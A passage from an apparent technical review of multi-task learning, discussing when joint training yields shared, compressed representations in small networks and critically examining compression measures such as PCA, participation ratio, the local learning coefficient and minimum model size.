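The formula relies on the answers being weighted sums of the variables. Parity tasks are different. Given three variables that are each + or −, each task asks whether a chosen subset contains an odd number of minus signs. There are seven non-empty subsets, and no parity is a weighted sum of the others, so linear heads need seven dimensions to answer all seven tasks, although there are only three variables.

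### Whether training finds the variables

Training may fail to find a compact representation even when one exists. In *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2023) study parity tasks whose labels depend on only r directions of a d-dimensional input. All the tasks share the hidden layer, and each has its own head. They prove that, with enough tasks and examples, one gradient step on the heads followed by one on the hidden layer is enough to make the hidden layer's weights point almost entirely along the relevant directions.

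Once each head has adjusted to its task, the gradient pushes the hidden layer to represent inputs similarly if they have the same label on most tasks. Two inputs with the same three signs agree on every task, but if any sign differs, they agree on only half of the possible parities. Together, the tasks therefore indicate which inputs the network should treat alike, and the irrelevant directions average out.

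A single random task usually lacks this information. With three signs there are eight parities, counting the trivial one for the empty subset, and only one of them depends on all three. To give single-task training its best chance, Collins and colleagues trained it on that one and compared it with sixteen random parities, for d = 32. They measured the hidden layer's largest component in irrelevant directions relative to its smallest component in relevant ones, so zero is perfect. The value started at 2.89, and after 800 steps it was:

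| Examples per task in each batch | One task that uses all three signs | Sixteen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.86 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 2.84 | 0.08 |
| 512 | 2.83 | 0.03 |

More data does not explain the difference, since sixteen tasks with 8 examples each use 128 examples per batch, a quarter of what the single task had in the last row. However, a parity of three signs is very hard to learn by gradient training, and sixteen random draws almost always include some parities of a single sign, which are much easier. Part of the benefit may come from these easy tasks, which help the network find the relevant directions. The theorem also requires on the order of 2ʳ × d × r tasks, which is about 6,000 here, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the simulation used far fewer.

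Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, reach a similar result without assuming a particular way of training. Their network sees 20 noisy measurements, scrambled by a fixed random network, of a point with D hidden coordinates. In each task, the network must decide on which side of a given line the point lies (or a hyperplane when D is above 2), and it answers all the tasks at once.

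They prove that if the measurements are noisy and there are at least D tasks whose lines point in independent directions, any network that gives the correct probabilities must encode an estimate of all D coordinates. This is because the distance from a point to a line can be calculated from the probability. With their noise level, a point estimated to lie 0.05 from a line is on the estimated side with a probability of about 87%, and one at 0.1 with about 99%. The distances from D such lines determine the point's position. Without noise, every probability is 0 or 1, so the distances can't be calculated.

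To test this, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 64 hidden units. These networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state. The researchers then fitted a linear probe, a linear model that predicts coordinates from a network's frozen activations, to points from three quarters of the plane and tested it on the remaining quarter. The probe accounted for a median of 96% of the variation in the coordinates, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 98%. The network itself had trained on points from the whole plane, so the held-out quarter was new only to the probe. When they raised D, probes did poorly on networks trained on fewer than D tasks and much better once the number of tasks reached D. After training on 24 tasks with D = 2, three directions held about 85% of the variation in activity, which is broadly consistent with the min(T, r) rule.

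### How much of this applies to transformers

The min(T, r) rule follows from linear algebra, so it holds for a transformer whose heads read weighted sums of common variables. Vafidis and colleagues also tested one-layer transformers, which performed almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as coordinates. Those transformers took continuous measurements as inputs, so they had no tokens or position vectors. The theorem excludes noise-free problems such as modular arithmetic, where inputs are exact and there is a single right answer.

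The penalty formula is exact for a feed-forward unit with a ReLU, but only approximate for one with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that many transformers use. It does not cover attention. The √T saving also takes a different form, because a feed-forward unit writes one vector into the shared trunk and the task heads read from there. The trunk's weights for a feature are still penalised only once when several heads use it. AdamW's decay is also not quite a penalty on squared weights. Xu's three-task runs, which never generalised without weight decay, are consistent with this kind of effect but do not show that the decay worked by making the tasks share features.

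These results may not always carry over to images. Lippl and Lindsey trained networks to distinguish two categories of image, with the classification of 98 other categories as the auxiliary task. Joint training helped a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, but gave a transformer no similar benefit. Training the transformer on the 98 categories first did help.

How the task is indicated to the network may also matter. Vafidis and colleagues gave a recurrent network two of their tasks one at a time, with an extra input that, like a task token, identified the current task. The network learned a separate solution for each task, and the point's coordinates could no longer be recovered from the network's activity. This was one small experiment on two tasks, and they note that such networks can still reuse their solutions when one task is a component of another.

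## How compression is measured

Shenouda and colleagues counted active hidden units, while Vafidis and colleagues counted the directions that held most of a network's activity. All such measures depend on choices like an accuracy threshold or a set of inputs, and two reasonable measures can rank the same networks in opposite orders.

### Activations: directions and degrees of freedom

To measure representation compression, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records one layer's activation vector for each, and subtracts the average vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix.

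Explained variance is the share of the total that the first few directions hold. To turn it into a number of dimensions, the researcher has to pick a cut-off, such as 90%. The participation ratio needs no cut-off:

PR = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²),

where v₁ to v_d are the eigenvalues. For eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1 it is 10²/34, or about 2.9. It is 1 if a single direction holds all the variance and d if all d directions hold equal amounts. A related count converts the variances into shares p of the total and takes the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p).

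| Eigenvalues | Directions for 90% of the variance | Participation ratio | Entropy-based count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 40, 4, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The last two rows differ only in that one direction grew tenfold. All three counts fall, although the other directions are unchanged and a task head can still read them by using larger weights. So a lower count after joint training may only mean that one direction grew.

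PCA counts straight directions, even when the data lie on a curve. If a network arranges the numbers 0 to 96 around a circle, one angle is enough to specify a number, but PCA finds two directions. Nonlinear estimators of intrinsic dimension try to count the degrees of freedom instead, often from distances between neighbouring points. Doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours within it if the data lie on a curve, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface.

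Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), in *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, tried 12 estimators of dimension, including PCA, on the activations of language models. Three gave no sensible results, and the others often gave different results on the same data. The study used only datasets with at least 10,000 examples so that the estimates would converge. The whole table for addition modulo 97 has 9,409 inputs, slightly fewer than this. If the final representation depends only on the sum, those inputs form 97 tight clusters, and an estimator based on nearest neighbours would mostly measure the scatter within each cluster.

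None of these counts gives the number of features a layer stores, because features can share directions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate that number with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They compute each entry's share of the total activation, take the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and divide by the number of neurons. For example, five equally used features in two neurons give a ratio of 2.5.

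Compression means more features per neuron when measured with an autoencoder, and fewer directions when measured by the participation ratio, so the same layer can look compressed by one measure and not by the other. The autoencoder measure also depends on how well the autoencoder has found the network's features.

### Weights: truncation, pruning and bits

Rank truncation uses the singular value decomposition (SVD) to write a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size, then keeps only the largest r of them. A 128 × 128 matrix has 16,384 entries, and each rank-one matrix takes 256 numbers to store, so truncation saves space only when r is below 64.

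The largest components of a weight change are not always the ones that matter for accuracy. Xu truncated the matrices of weight changes since the start of training to rank 50, which kept about 88% of their squared size, but accuracy stayed at chance. This test differs from truncating the weights themselves, because a low-rank change added to a random starting matrix still gives a full-rank matrix.

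Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. The compressed description must also record which weights remain. If half of them do, this record takes about one bit per original weight, so pruning half of a network's 4-bit weights saves only a quarter of the space. If the researcher retrains the network after pruning, the result also reflects any performance that retraining recovered.

A network that fails the truncation or pruning test is not necessarily complicated, because failure partly reflects how sensitive the network is to any disturbance of its weights. Xu also multiplied the entire weight change by 0.95, and accuracy fell to chance. This scaling removes no information, since dividing by 0.95 restores the original exactly.

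*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which counting the directions needed to keep accuracy can indicate compression that is not present in the network's outputs. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score, so a truncated network can stay accurate while its output probabilities differ considerably from those of the full network.

Minimum description length is the principle behind description compression. In a two-part code, the sender transmits the network first and then whatever the receiver needs to recover the data from its predictions:

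total bits = bits for the weights + Σ log₂(1 / probability of the correct answer).

If the single-task network from the running example gives every correct sum a probability of 99%, the second part takes about 140 bits for the whole addition table, while writing the table out takes about 62,000. The network is the shorter description only if its 290,401 weights can be stored in an average of about 0.2 bits each or less.

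Running a file compressor on the weights gives a poor estimate of a network's complexity, because the compressed file mostly stores noise. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) describes a method that coarsens the weights while keeping the loss within a chosen tolerance, then compresses the result. A larger tolerance gives a smaller file, so networks can be compared only at the same tolerance. With several tasks, the tolerance should apply to each task's loss, since a limit on the average loss could allow the coarser network to fail one task completely. The file size is only an upper limit on complexity, because a better compressor might find a shorter description.

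### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings give the same function. It measures the complexity of a trained solution with the local learning coefficient (LLC). The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to the power LLC as ε shrinks. A low LLC means this volume is relatively large, so the weights do not need to be very precise.

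Suppose the loss is a² + b² for two weights a and b. The region where the loss is below ε is then a disc of area πε, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) is 1. If the loss is a² alone, b can take any value, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε and the LLC is 1/2. In a regular statistical model, where different weights always give different functions, the LLC is half the number of parameters. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that this rule does not hold for neural networks.

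In the earlier three-weight network, whose two heads output 2x and 3x, the first task alone imposes one condition on the weights and has an LLC of 1/2. The two tasks together impose two conditions, so the LLC is 1. Two separate networks, one for each task, have an LLC of 1/2 each, which also adds up to 1. Sharing a weight therefore reduces the number of weights from four to three but leaves the total LLC unchanged.

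At a solution that performs both tasks perfectly, the LLC for the combined loss is at least as high as the LLC for one task's loss, because adding a loss can only shrink the region of low-loss weights. Training on one task alone might still end at a different solution with a higher LLC.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the LLC to description length. They prove that a two-part code exists whose cost beyond the ideal code grows as LLC × log n, where n is the number of examples. They also argue, less formally, that rounding the weights while keeping the loss within ε takes about

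(LLC / number of weights) × log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. In language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the point at which rounding raised the loss by 0.5 rose in a straight line with the estimated LLC over a large part of training.

Researchers can only estimate the LLC of a transformer. The usual method goes back to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). It starts from the trained weights and takes a random walk nearby, guided by the loss and with a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

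LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss on the walk − loss at the start),

where β sets how strongly the loss restrains the walk. The result can depend on the settings of the walk. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used a step size of 0.003 in one experiment and 0.0005 in another to keep the estimates stable. Without known values to compare against, it is hard to tell whether the walk has run long enough, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out.

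The LLC also depends on the architecture and the loss. If a researcher measures a joint network on the combined loss and a single-task network on its own loss, a difference in LLC may reflect both the different solutions and the different losses. Measuring both networks on the main task's loss would be fairer.

No published study appears to have applied the LLC or description length to a small transformer trained jointly on different operations, such as addition and multiplication, and compared it with a single-task network. The closest is *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). They trained two-layer transformers of 2.65 million parameters on between 1 and 32,768 regression tasks, and on an unlimited supply of them. In each task, the network reads input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule with some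 noise, and predicts the next output.

Networks trained on few tasks ended up specialised in them. The estimated LLC, a measure of the solution's complexity, rose with the number of tasks before levelling off above 32. With very many tasks, it approached the value for the network trained on the unlimited supply. All the tasks were of one kind, so the result may not carry over to mixtures of different operations.

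*Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (2023) analyses learning coefficients for linear networks with several tasks. *The Information-Theoretic Benefit of Shared Representations under Orthogonality Constraints* (2026) proves that representing several functions jointly can take fewer bits than representing each separately, provided they share a component that is hard to represent. This result compares a joint model with the separate models combined, so it does not show that a joint network is simpler than a network for one task.

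### Minimum model size

Both and colleagues measured capacity compression by the minimum model size. To estimate it, they fitted a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape to a plateau, to accuracy against the total number of parameters, using networks with embeddings of 8 to 362 dimensions. The minimum model size is the number of parameters at which the curve reaches 80% of its plateau.

Because the threshold is relative, it can correspond to different accuracies on different tasks. If a mixture of tasks levels off at 60% accuracy, the curve passes the threshold at 48%. The minimum size also depends on the curve's slope, since 80% of the plateau lies above the midpoint. Two tasks with the same midpoint can therefore have different minimum sizes if one curve is steeper.

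The number of parameters in a transformer layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so a sixfold reduction in parameters corresponds to layers about 2.4 times narrower. The fitted size also depends on how reliably training succeeds, since many of Wu and colleagues' runs fell short at a width where a joint solution exists.

### The training path

The trajectory dimension k* describes the route training took through weight space. Xu saved all the weights at regular intervals, subtracted the starting weights from up to 100 of these checkpoints, and found the principal directions of these differences without subtracting their average. To rebuild the final network, Xu added its components along the first k directions to the starting weights. The value k* is the smallest k at which every task exceeds 90% accuracy on held-out pairs.

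k* gives some information about the shape of the training path, but it does not measure description compression. A k* of 5 does not mean that five numbers describe the network, because the five directions must also be stored. Each direction contains as many numbers as the network has weights, so storing five takes five times the space of the final weights. In addition, a single direction chosen after training is always enough to reach the final weights, because a straight line connects them to the starting point.

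Carroll and colleagues caution that PCA of data recorded over time needs careful interpretation, because even random movement can look low-dimensional. After the average is subtracted, a long random walk in a space with very many dimensions has about 61% of its variance along its first principal direction and about 83% along its first three.

The number of directions needed can depend heavily on the accuracy threshold. In Xu's largest network at the lowest weight decay, 4 directions were enough to keep 95% of the original accuracy, but keeping 99% took more than 30. As Xu added tasks, the share of the path's variance in its first direction fell, which suggests a more complex path, but k* did not rise. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu also uses k* for a different quantity that is not comparable with this one, the position of the most prominent gap among the singular values of a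 short window of weight updates.

### Two measures of something else

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of representations of the same N inputs. Put each set in a matrix with one row per input and subtract each column's average to get X and Y. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score does not change if someone rotates a representation or multiplies all of it by a constant.

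The CKA of a representation with itself is 1, however many directions it uses. CKA can also stay high when directions are removed. If the covariance matrix of X has eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1, and Y is a copy of X that keeps only the two directions with eigenvalue 4, the CKA between X and Y is √(32/34), or about 0.97.

The number of inputs also affects the score. Two unrelated sets of N random vectors of width d have a CKA of about d/(N + d). With a width of 128 and only the 97 numbers as inputs, that is 0.57. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, compared layers of width 256 on 4,096 inputs, for which the same formula gives 0.06.

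Linear probes, which Vafidis and colleagues used to recover coordinates, test what can be read easily from a frozen network's activations. The researcher fits the probe on some inputs and tests it on others. Meng and colleagues probed for properties of permutations that were not among the training tasks, such as the number of elements that stay in place. They read the activations just before the token that names the property, so the activations could not depend on which property the network would be asked to compute.

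A high probe score shows that the property is available, perhaps along a single low-variance direction, but doesn't measure how much else the representation contains. A less compressed representation can even score higher. In the earlier example of parity tasks on three signs, linear probes can read all seven parities only if the representation has at least seven dimensions.

### Controls for a sound comparison

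Whichever measure researchers use, they need to compare the joint network with a single-task network that has the same trunk. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows why. It describes a network that both classifies machine faults and predicts a machine's remaining life, and compares it first with single-task networks of other designs, then with versions of the same network that have only one head. The single-head versions were slightly better on every measure, with 85.01% accuracy on fault classification against 84.12% for the joint network, though the differences were within the noise. The joint network used about half as many parameters as the two single-head versions together, but that saving comes from sharing the trunk.

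The joint and single-task networks also have to receive the same amount of training on each task. Meng and colleagues trained every network for 20,000 steps of 64 examples, or 1.28 million examples in total. A joint network trained on sixteen tasks in equal proportions therefore sees only 80,000 examples of each. Matching the 1.28 million examples per task that a single-task network sees would require training the joint network sixteen times longer. Either choice can bias the comparison, so it is safest to run both. This problem does not arise when every example has a label for every task, as in Xu's networks.

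An untrained network is a useful baseline because the architecture alone can produce structure. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the random inner layers of a two-layer transformer and trained only its embeddings and output layer. With a width of 1,024, the model reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums modulo 199, and its embeddings formed circles in a low-dimensional subspace. A compact representation can therefore form without training the inner layers. Probes need the same baseline, because those used by Meng and colleagues scored well above zero on a transformer with random weights.

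Comparing networks with different accuracies can make the less accurate one look more efficient. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), the estimated training cost of five separate networks was 4.8 times that of one joint network. However, the joint network had a mean accuracy of 0.764, against 0.868 for the separate ones, a difference the paper notes. The joint network may have had a lower training cost partly because it had not fully learned some tasks. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing networks when they reach the same accuracy on each task, or by plotting the measure against accuracy.

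Finally, the comparison needs several seeds, with results reported for each as well as the average. Studies in this area often use three, which is few for measures that vary this much. At one weight decay setting, Xu's two-task networks had k* values of 6, 10 and 7, so a difference of one or two directions between single runs means little.

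## Whether joint training lets smaller networks learn a task

Both and colleagues found that one network could learn some pairs of tasks with fewer parameters than the harder task needed alone, but they found the opposite for other pairs. They published their work in 2025 and revised it in February 2026, changing the network, the tasks and the main claim.

### Nested operations, solved in steps

The problems come from ListOps, a set of artificial exercises with nested operations on short lists of numbers. The operations include the maximum (MAX), the median (MED), the sum modulo n (ADD) and the product modulo n (PROD). Modulo 10, for example, ADD(1, 2, ADD(3, 4)) becomes ADD(1, 2, 7), which is 0 because the total is 10.

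The training examples spell out these intermediate steps, and the network has to write them before its final answer. Transformers that had to answer directly failed on problems nested three deep, even with more than 10 million parameters. So the experiments mostly measure how large a network must be to learn single steps, such as adding three numbers.

The first version of the paper used ordinary transformers with several layers. The revised version uses a recurrent transformer, which applies a single block of attention and feed-forward computation several times, so extra depth adds no parameters. According to Both and colleagues, suitable pairs of tasks save parameters in either design.

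To test generalisation, they kept 100 triplets of numbers, such as 7, 4, 9, out of the training examples. Every test problem contains at least one of these triplets. The paper gives the number of possible triplets as 1,000, which is correct only modulo 10. Modulo 42 there are 74,088, so excluding 100 would remove about one in 740.

Passing the test also does not prove that a network has found the rule for addition. The 1,000 triplets include the same numbers in different orders, such as 7, 4, 9 and 9, 4, 7 (there would be 220 if order did not matter), so a network may have seen the same three numbers in another order during training. It could also add the numbers two at a time from a memorised table of pairs.

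### Gains for some pairs and losses for others

Both and colleagues compared the minimum size for the hard task alone with the minimum size for the mixture. A ratio above 1 means that the mixture needed the smaller network:

| Tasks trained together | Size alone ÷ size for the mixture |
|---|---|
| ADD with PROD, modulus not prime | 3.6 ± 1.6 |
| PROD with MAX | 3.3 ± 1.3 |
| ADD with PROD, modulus prime | 0.85 ± 0.25 |
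| ADD with MAX and PROD | 0.77 ± 0.13 |

When the modulus was not prime, a network could typically learn ADD and PROD together with less than a third of the parameters that ADD needed alone. MAX helped PROD at prime moduli too. But at prime moduli, ADD with PROD needed a network about 18% larger than ADD alone, although the spread includes no difference. The mixture of ADD, MAX and PROD needed about 30% more parameters. Pairing ADD with another operation, NADD, did not produce the saving either.

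PROD is also hard to learn at prime moduli, so one network trained on both ADD and PROD was probably still smaller than two separate networks combined. Sharing a trunk almost guarantees this.

### Why the divisors of the modulus matter

The gap between prime and non-prime moduli may come from divisibility. If a number d divides the modulus, the remainder of a modular sum after division by d depends only on the remainders of the numbers added. Modulo 42, for example, an even number plus an odd one is always odd, and 30 + 25 gives 13. Modulo 43 the same sum gives 12, which is even, because subtracting 43 flips the parity. A network learning addition modulo 42 can therefore group numbers by their remainders and work out part of the answer from the groups, but a prime modulus has no such groups.

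Products follow the same rule, but they make the groups much easier to discover. A product modulo 42 is even if any factor is even, which happens for seven out of eight random triplets. A network that can tell odd from even therefore gets some benefit from each number separately. The parity of a sum of three numbers depends on all three, so knowing only two of them gives no information about it. Collins and colleagues found that gradient training has great difficulty with a parity of this kind. PROD may lead a network to a grouping that ADD could use but rarely finds.

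The embeddings in Both and colleagues' networks fit this account. They measured how well the embeddings of networks with more than 80% accuracy separated the numbers by remainder. Modulo 42, the embeddings formed clusters for the remainders after division by 2, 3 and 6, and sometimes 4. Four does not divide 42, and they suggest that its clusters may be a by-product of those for 2. Modulo 45, there were clusters for 3 and 5. Modulo 43, which is prime, there were no strong clusters. Networks trained on both tasks had strong clusters only when networks trained on PROD alone had them, which suggests that PROD supplied the structure.

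In the first version, networks trained on MAX and MED arranged the numbers in order, which makes sense for tasks that depend on which number is larger. Networks trained on mixtures that included ADD also separated odd from even numbers. Networks trained on ADD alone had embeddings that looked random, even when they scored about 99% on the test, but Both and colleagues note in an appendix that these networks also roughly separated odd from even numbers. Network size may explain part of the difference, because only the larger networks learned ADD alone, and spare capacity allows less orderly representations.

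### Compatible and incompatible tasks

Two tasks seem to be compatible in this setting when one arrangement of the embeddings serves both. Having the same abstract structure is not enough. ADD and PROD modulo a prime are almost the same task, but they need the numbers in different orders, and joint training on them did not help.

Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, chose an auxiliary task much closer to the main one, the same sum with a modulus several times larger. Eight numbers between 0 and 30 add up to at most 240, so the total can wrap around up to seven times modulo 31 but never modulo 248. The task modulo 248 is therefore ordinary addition, which is much easier to learn, and its answer also determines the answer modulo 31.

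With 100,000 training examples, a four-layer transformer trained with an auxiliary task reached 89.1% on sums of eight numbers modulo 31. The same amount of data was not enough for an earlier method, which makes training easier by putting many zeros into the inputs. This shows that a well-chosen auxiliary task can make a problem learnable at a fixed network size. The experiment does not measure capacity compression, because it compared training methods without varying the network size.

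Unrelated tasks can compete for a small network's capacity. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports training small transformers on arithmetic together with facts about capital cities. When the models were trained on arithmetic alone, only the smallest extrapolated to held-out cases. After training on both, it scored below 40% on addition and subtraction, and no model solved the held-out cases.

*Why is A+B Better Than B?*, by Nguyen, Huang and colleagues, models two tasks as routes through a shared graph of steps. In this theoretical model, joint training has a clear advantage when neither task's data cover the whole route that the main task needs but the two together do. Training on the main task's data alone then carries a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the missing stretch. MAX does not supply missing steps of a multiplication, so the gains for PROD with MAX probably have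 a different cause, such as better embeddings.

### What the shuffled table can and cannot rule out

To check whether number structure explains the benefit, Both and colleagues shuffled the answers in the addition table. They kept the table symmetric, so a + b and b + a still had the same answer, but the answers were no longer related to the numerical order of the inputs. If MAX and MED helped ADD only by providing more training signal, they should have helped with the shuffled table too.

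Modulo 26, networks trained jointly on MAX, MED and shuffled addition never exceeded about 20% accuracy on the shuffled sums, although large enough networks could learn the shuffled table alone. This looks like negative transfer, and it supports the idea that the benefit for real addition depends on the structure of the numbers. The evidence modulo 10 is less clear, because the mixture with shuffled addition needed fewer parameters than real addition alone. Both and colleagues also write, in an appendix caption of the first version, that joint training helps even with random tables.

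Networks trained only on shuffled addition passed the test on held-out triplets at a slightly smaller size than networks trained only on real addition. A shuffled table has no rule except its symmetry, so these networks must have relied on memorised entries. Networks trained only on real addition could have done the same, and their random-looking embeddings are consistent with that.

As a control, Caruana shuffled the labels of the auxiliary tasks, whereas Both and colleagues shuffled the main task. Shuffling the main task shows that it needs structure before MAX and MED can help. To find out whether the content of the auxiliary task matters, Both and colleagues would have to train ADD together with a shuffled version of MAX or MED. That test is missing, and it is needed because Nakhleh and colleagues showed that even a second task with random labels can change a network's answers to the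 main one.

A smaller experiment in the first version comes closer to a fair test of generalisation. It used single, unnested triplets modulo 10. One group of networks trained on 900 ADD triplets, and another trained on the same 900 triplets labelled for ADD, MAX and MED (2,700 examples). Both groups therefore had the same main-task examples, and both were tested on the other 100 ADD triplets. With early stopping, the jointly trained networks reached 100% test accuracy, while the ADD-only networks reached about 50% according to the text and about 80% according to a caption.

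However, the early stopping rule puts the ADD-only networks at a disadvantage. It ends a run when the training loss stops changing for a while, and Both and colleagues observed that the loss of ADD-only networks tends to plateau for long periods. When they let the runs continue for 50,000 steps, networks trained on ADD alone learned it too, but they needed to be much larger. Some of Manir and Rupa's transformers took more than 50,000 steps to grok addition, so even longer runs could further reduce the minimum size for ADD alone.

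### Two versions and several numbers that do not match

In the first version, Both and colleagues presented joint training as helpful in general. They used addition modulo 10 and modulo 26, and ADD alone was the hardest task, needing at least twice as many parameters as any mixture containing it. More tasks also seemed to be better, since mixing all four operations (MAX, MIN, MED and ADD) was easier than mixing three, which was easier than mixing two.

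Neither 10 nor 26 is prime. The revised version covers many moduli, adds PROD, and makes the narrower claim that joint training reduces the minimum network size when the tasks are compatible. The ratio for ADD, MAX and PROD is 0.77, so adding more tasks does not always help.

The first version's measure of success also favoured mixtures. It counted a task as learned when the fitted curve reached 50%, and the test for a mixture contained all of its operations. On this test, networks trained on MAX, MED and shuffled addition scored as much as 80% while getting at most about 20% of the shuffled sums right. A network can therefore pass the 50% mark without learning the hard operation. In at least one case the network had learned all three operations, as Both and colleagues showed by testing a network of width 96 on each of them separately. The revised version's 80% threshold reduces this problem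 but does not remove it unless the test covers only the hard task.

Several figures in the revised version disagree with each other:

| Result | One figure | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for ADD with PROD | 3.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Saving for permutation tasks | 5 to 6 times | 1.1k against 1.9k parameters, or 1.7 times |
| Accuracy with shuffled addition | 60% | About 20% |
| Threshold for the minimum size | 80% in the main text | 50% in appendix plots |

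Some of these discrepancies may have harmless explanations. The two accuracies for shuffled addition could come from different tests, one on the whole mixture and one on the shuffled sums. The different thresholds could account for some of the differences in size, since 50% and 80% mark different points on the same curve. The permutation result is harder to explain, because a factor of 5 or 6 and a factor of 1.7 would lead to different conclusions. The main effect has the same direction in both versions and at many moduli, but its exact size is uncertain.

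### The small network could hold the solution all along

In the most informative experiment, Both and colleagues tested whether a small network fails at ADD because it is too small. They trained a network on ADD and PROD together, then gradually removed PROD until only ADD remained. This network passed 95% accuracy, while one trained only on ADD from the start stayed near 15%.

This would show little if the second network were larger, and the text does not give the sizes for this comparison. In a similar experiment in the appendix, both networks had embeddings of width 48, which is too small to learn ADD alone under the standard recipe. The network that trained first on MAX and MED learned ADD as soon as ADD appeared in its training data, even though it never saw problems that mixed ADD with the other two. It gradually forgot MAX and MED but kept its orderly embeddings. The method worked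 down to a width of 24, at a network size that Both and colleagues describe as seven times below the minimum for ADD alone.

At the end of this experiment, the network performs only ADD. Its weights show that a network of that size can solve ADD, although training on ADD alone failed to find a solution. Joint training allowed training to find one, but it did not reduce the size of the smallest network that can do addition. The reduction that Both and colleagues report is in the network size needed for training to succeed.

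There is good evidence from other tasks that the smallest network that can do a task can be much smaller than the smallest one that learns it through training. In AdderBoard, a public contest maintained by Papailiopoulos, people build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The smallest entry with weights set by hand has 10 parameters, while the smallest trained entry has 62. The first two trained entries, made by AI coding agents, had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters.

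Zarechnev (2026), in *MicroAdder*, later trained one with 57 parameters. So the smallest trained network for one fixed task shrank by a factor of more than 100 as people improved the architecture and the training, with no second task involved. (The contest counts a weight used in several places only once, and many of the gains came from such reuse.)

One of Zarechnev's improvements was changing the mix of training examples. Additions with long chains of carries, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, are very rare among random pairs, so Zarechnev included many more of them at first and then reduced their share on a fixed schedule. About one random start in ten succeeded at 75 parameters with the old mix, while all three succeeded at 74 with the new one. That is only three runs, but the effect resembles what Both and colleagues found, in that different training data made a solution reachable at almost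 the same size.

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote the weights of transformers directly in code instead of training them. The 13 algorithmic tasks included multiplication, sorting and finding the greatest common divisor. Using Claude Opus 5.5, the agent solved all 13, with perfect accuracy on 2,000 new examples of each. The smallest accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters.

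Two weaker models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, were also almost always accurate, but the median sizes of their smallest networks were about 41,600 and 100,000 parameters. The smallest size found therefore depends heavily on who or what is searching, and gradient training is just one kind of search.

None of these tasks is the nested modular arithmetic that Both and colleagues used, so the numbers do not show how small a network for ADD could be. But they make it likely that the minimum sizes in Both and colleagues' experiments are well above what the tasks require.

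*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why training needs the extra room. It studies parities that depend on only a few of many inputs, and shows that a wider network is more likely to have some neurons that happen to start in a good position to learn the relevant inputs. Extra width works like running many searches at once, so a task can take a larger network to learn than to perform. On this view, an auxiliary task such as PROD or MAX could replace some of the extra width by steering the embeddings towards a useful arrangement.

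### Identical tasks that training fails to share

Joint training does not always find the shared solution, even when the tasks are almost identical. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained language models on text written in several copies of the same vocabulary. Each copy had its own token for "apple", for example, and each passage used the tokens of one copy. The copies had identical grammar and content, so a network could in principle learn the language once and use it for all of them.

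A network of 41.9 million parameters trained on eight copies of the language needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss as one trained on a single copy. It also levelled off at a higher loss. The same happened at other sizes from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters. The networks were largely learning the language again for each copy, and the repeated versions competed for capacity.

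Howe and Wingate then showed that a shared solution existed. They gave the copies of each word the same embedding at the start of training and let the embeddings change freely afterwards. Networks that started this way learned as quickly as those trained on a single copy and reached the same final loss. Ordinary training could therefore keep and improve a shared solution if it began near one, but it did not find one from a random start. Pretraining on MAX and MED seems to have helped ADD in a similar way, by giving the embeddings a good starting point before training on the hard task.

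Weight decay should favour shared features by penalising them less, but that is not enough if training never gets close to a shared solution. When Howe and Wingate varied the decay from 0 to 0.2 in a network of 14.7 million parameters, the final loss barely changed. Decay did help in one setting, with six copies and three quarters of the training data consisting of the same passage in two of them. With five copies and the same paired data, it made no difference.

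## Grokking several arithmetic operations in one network

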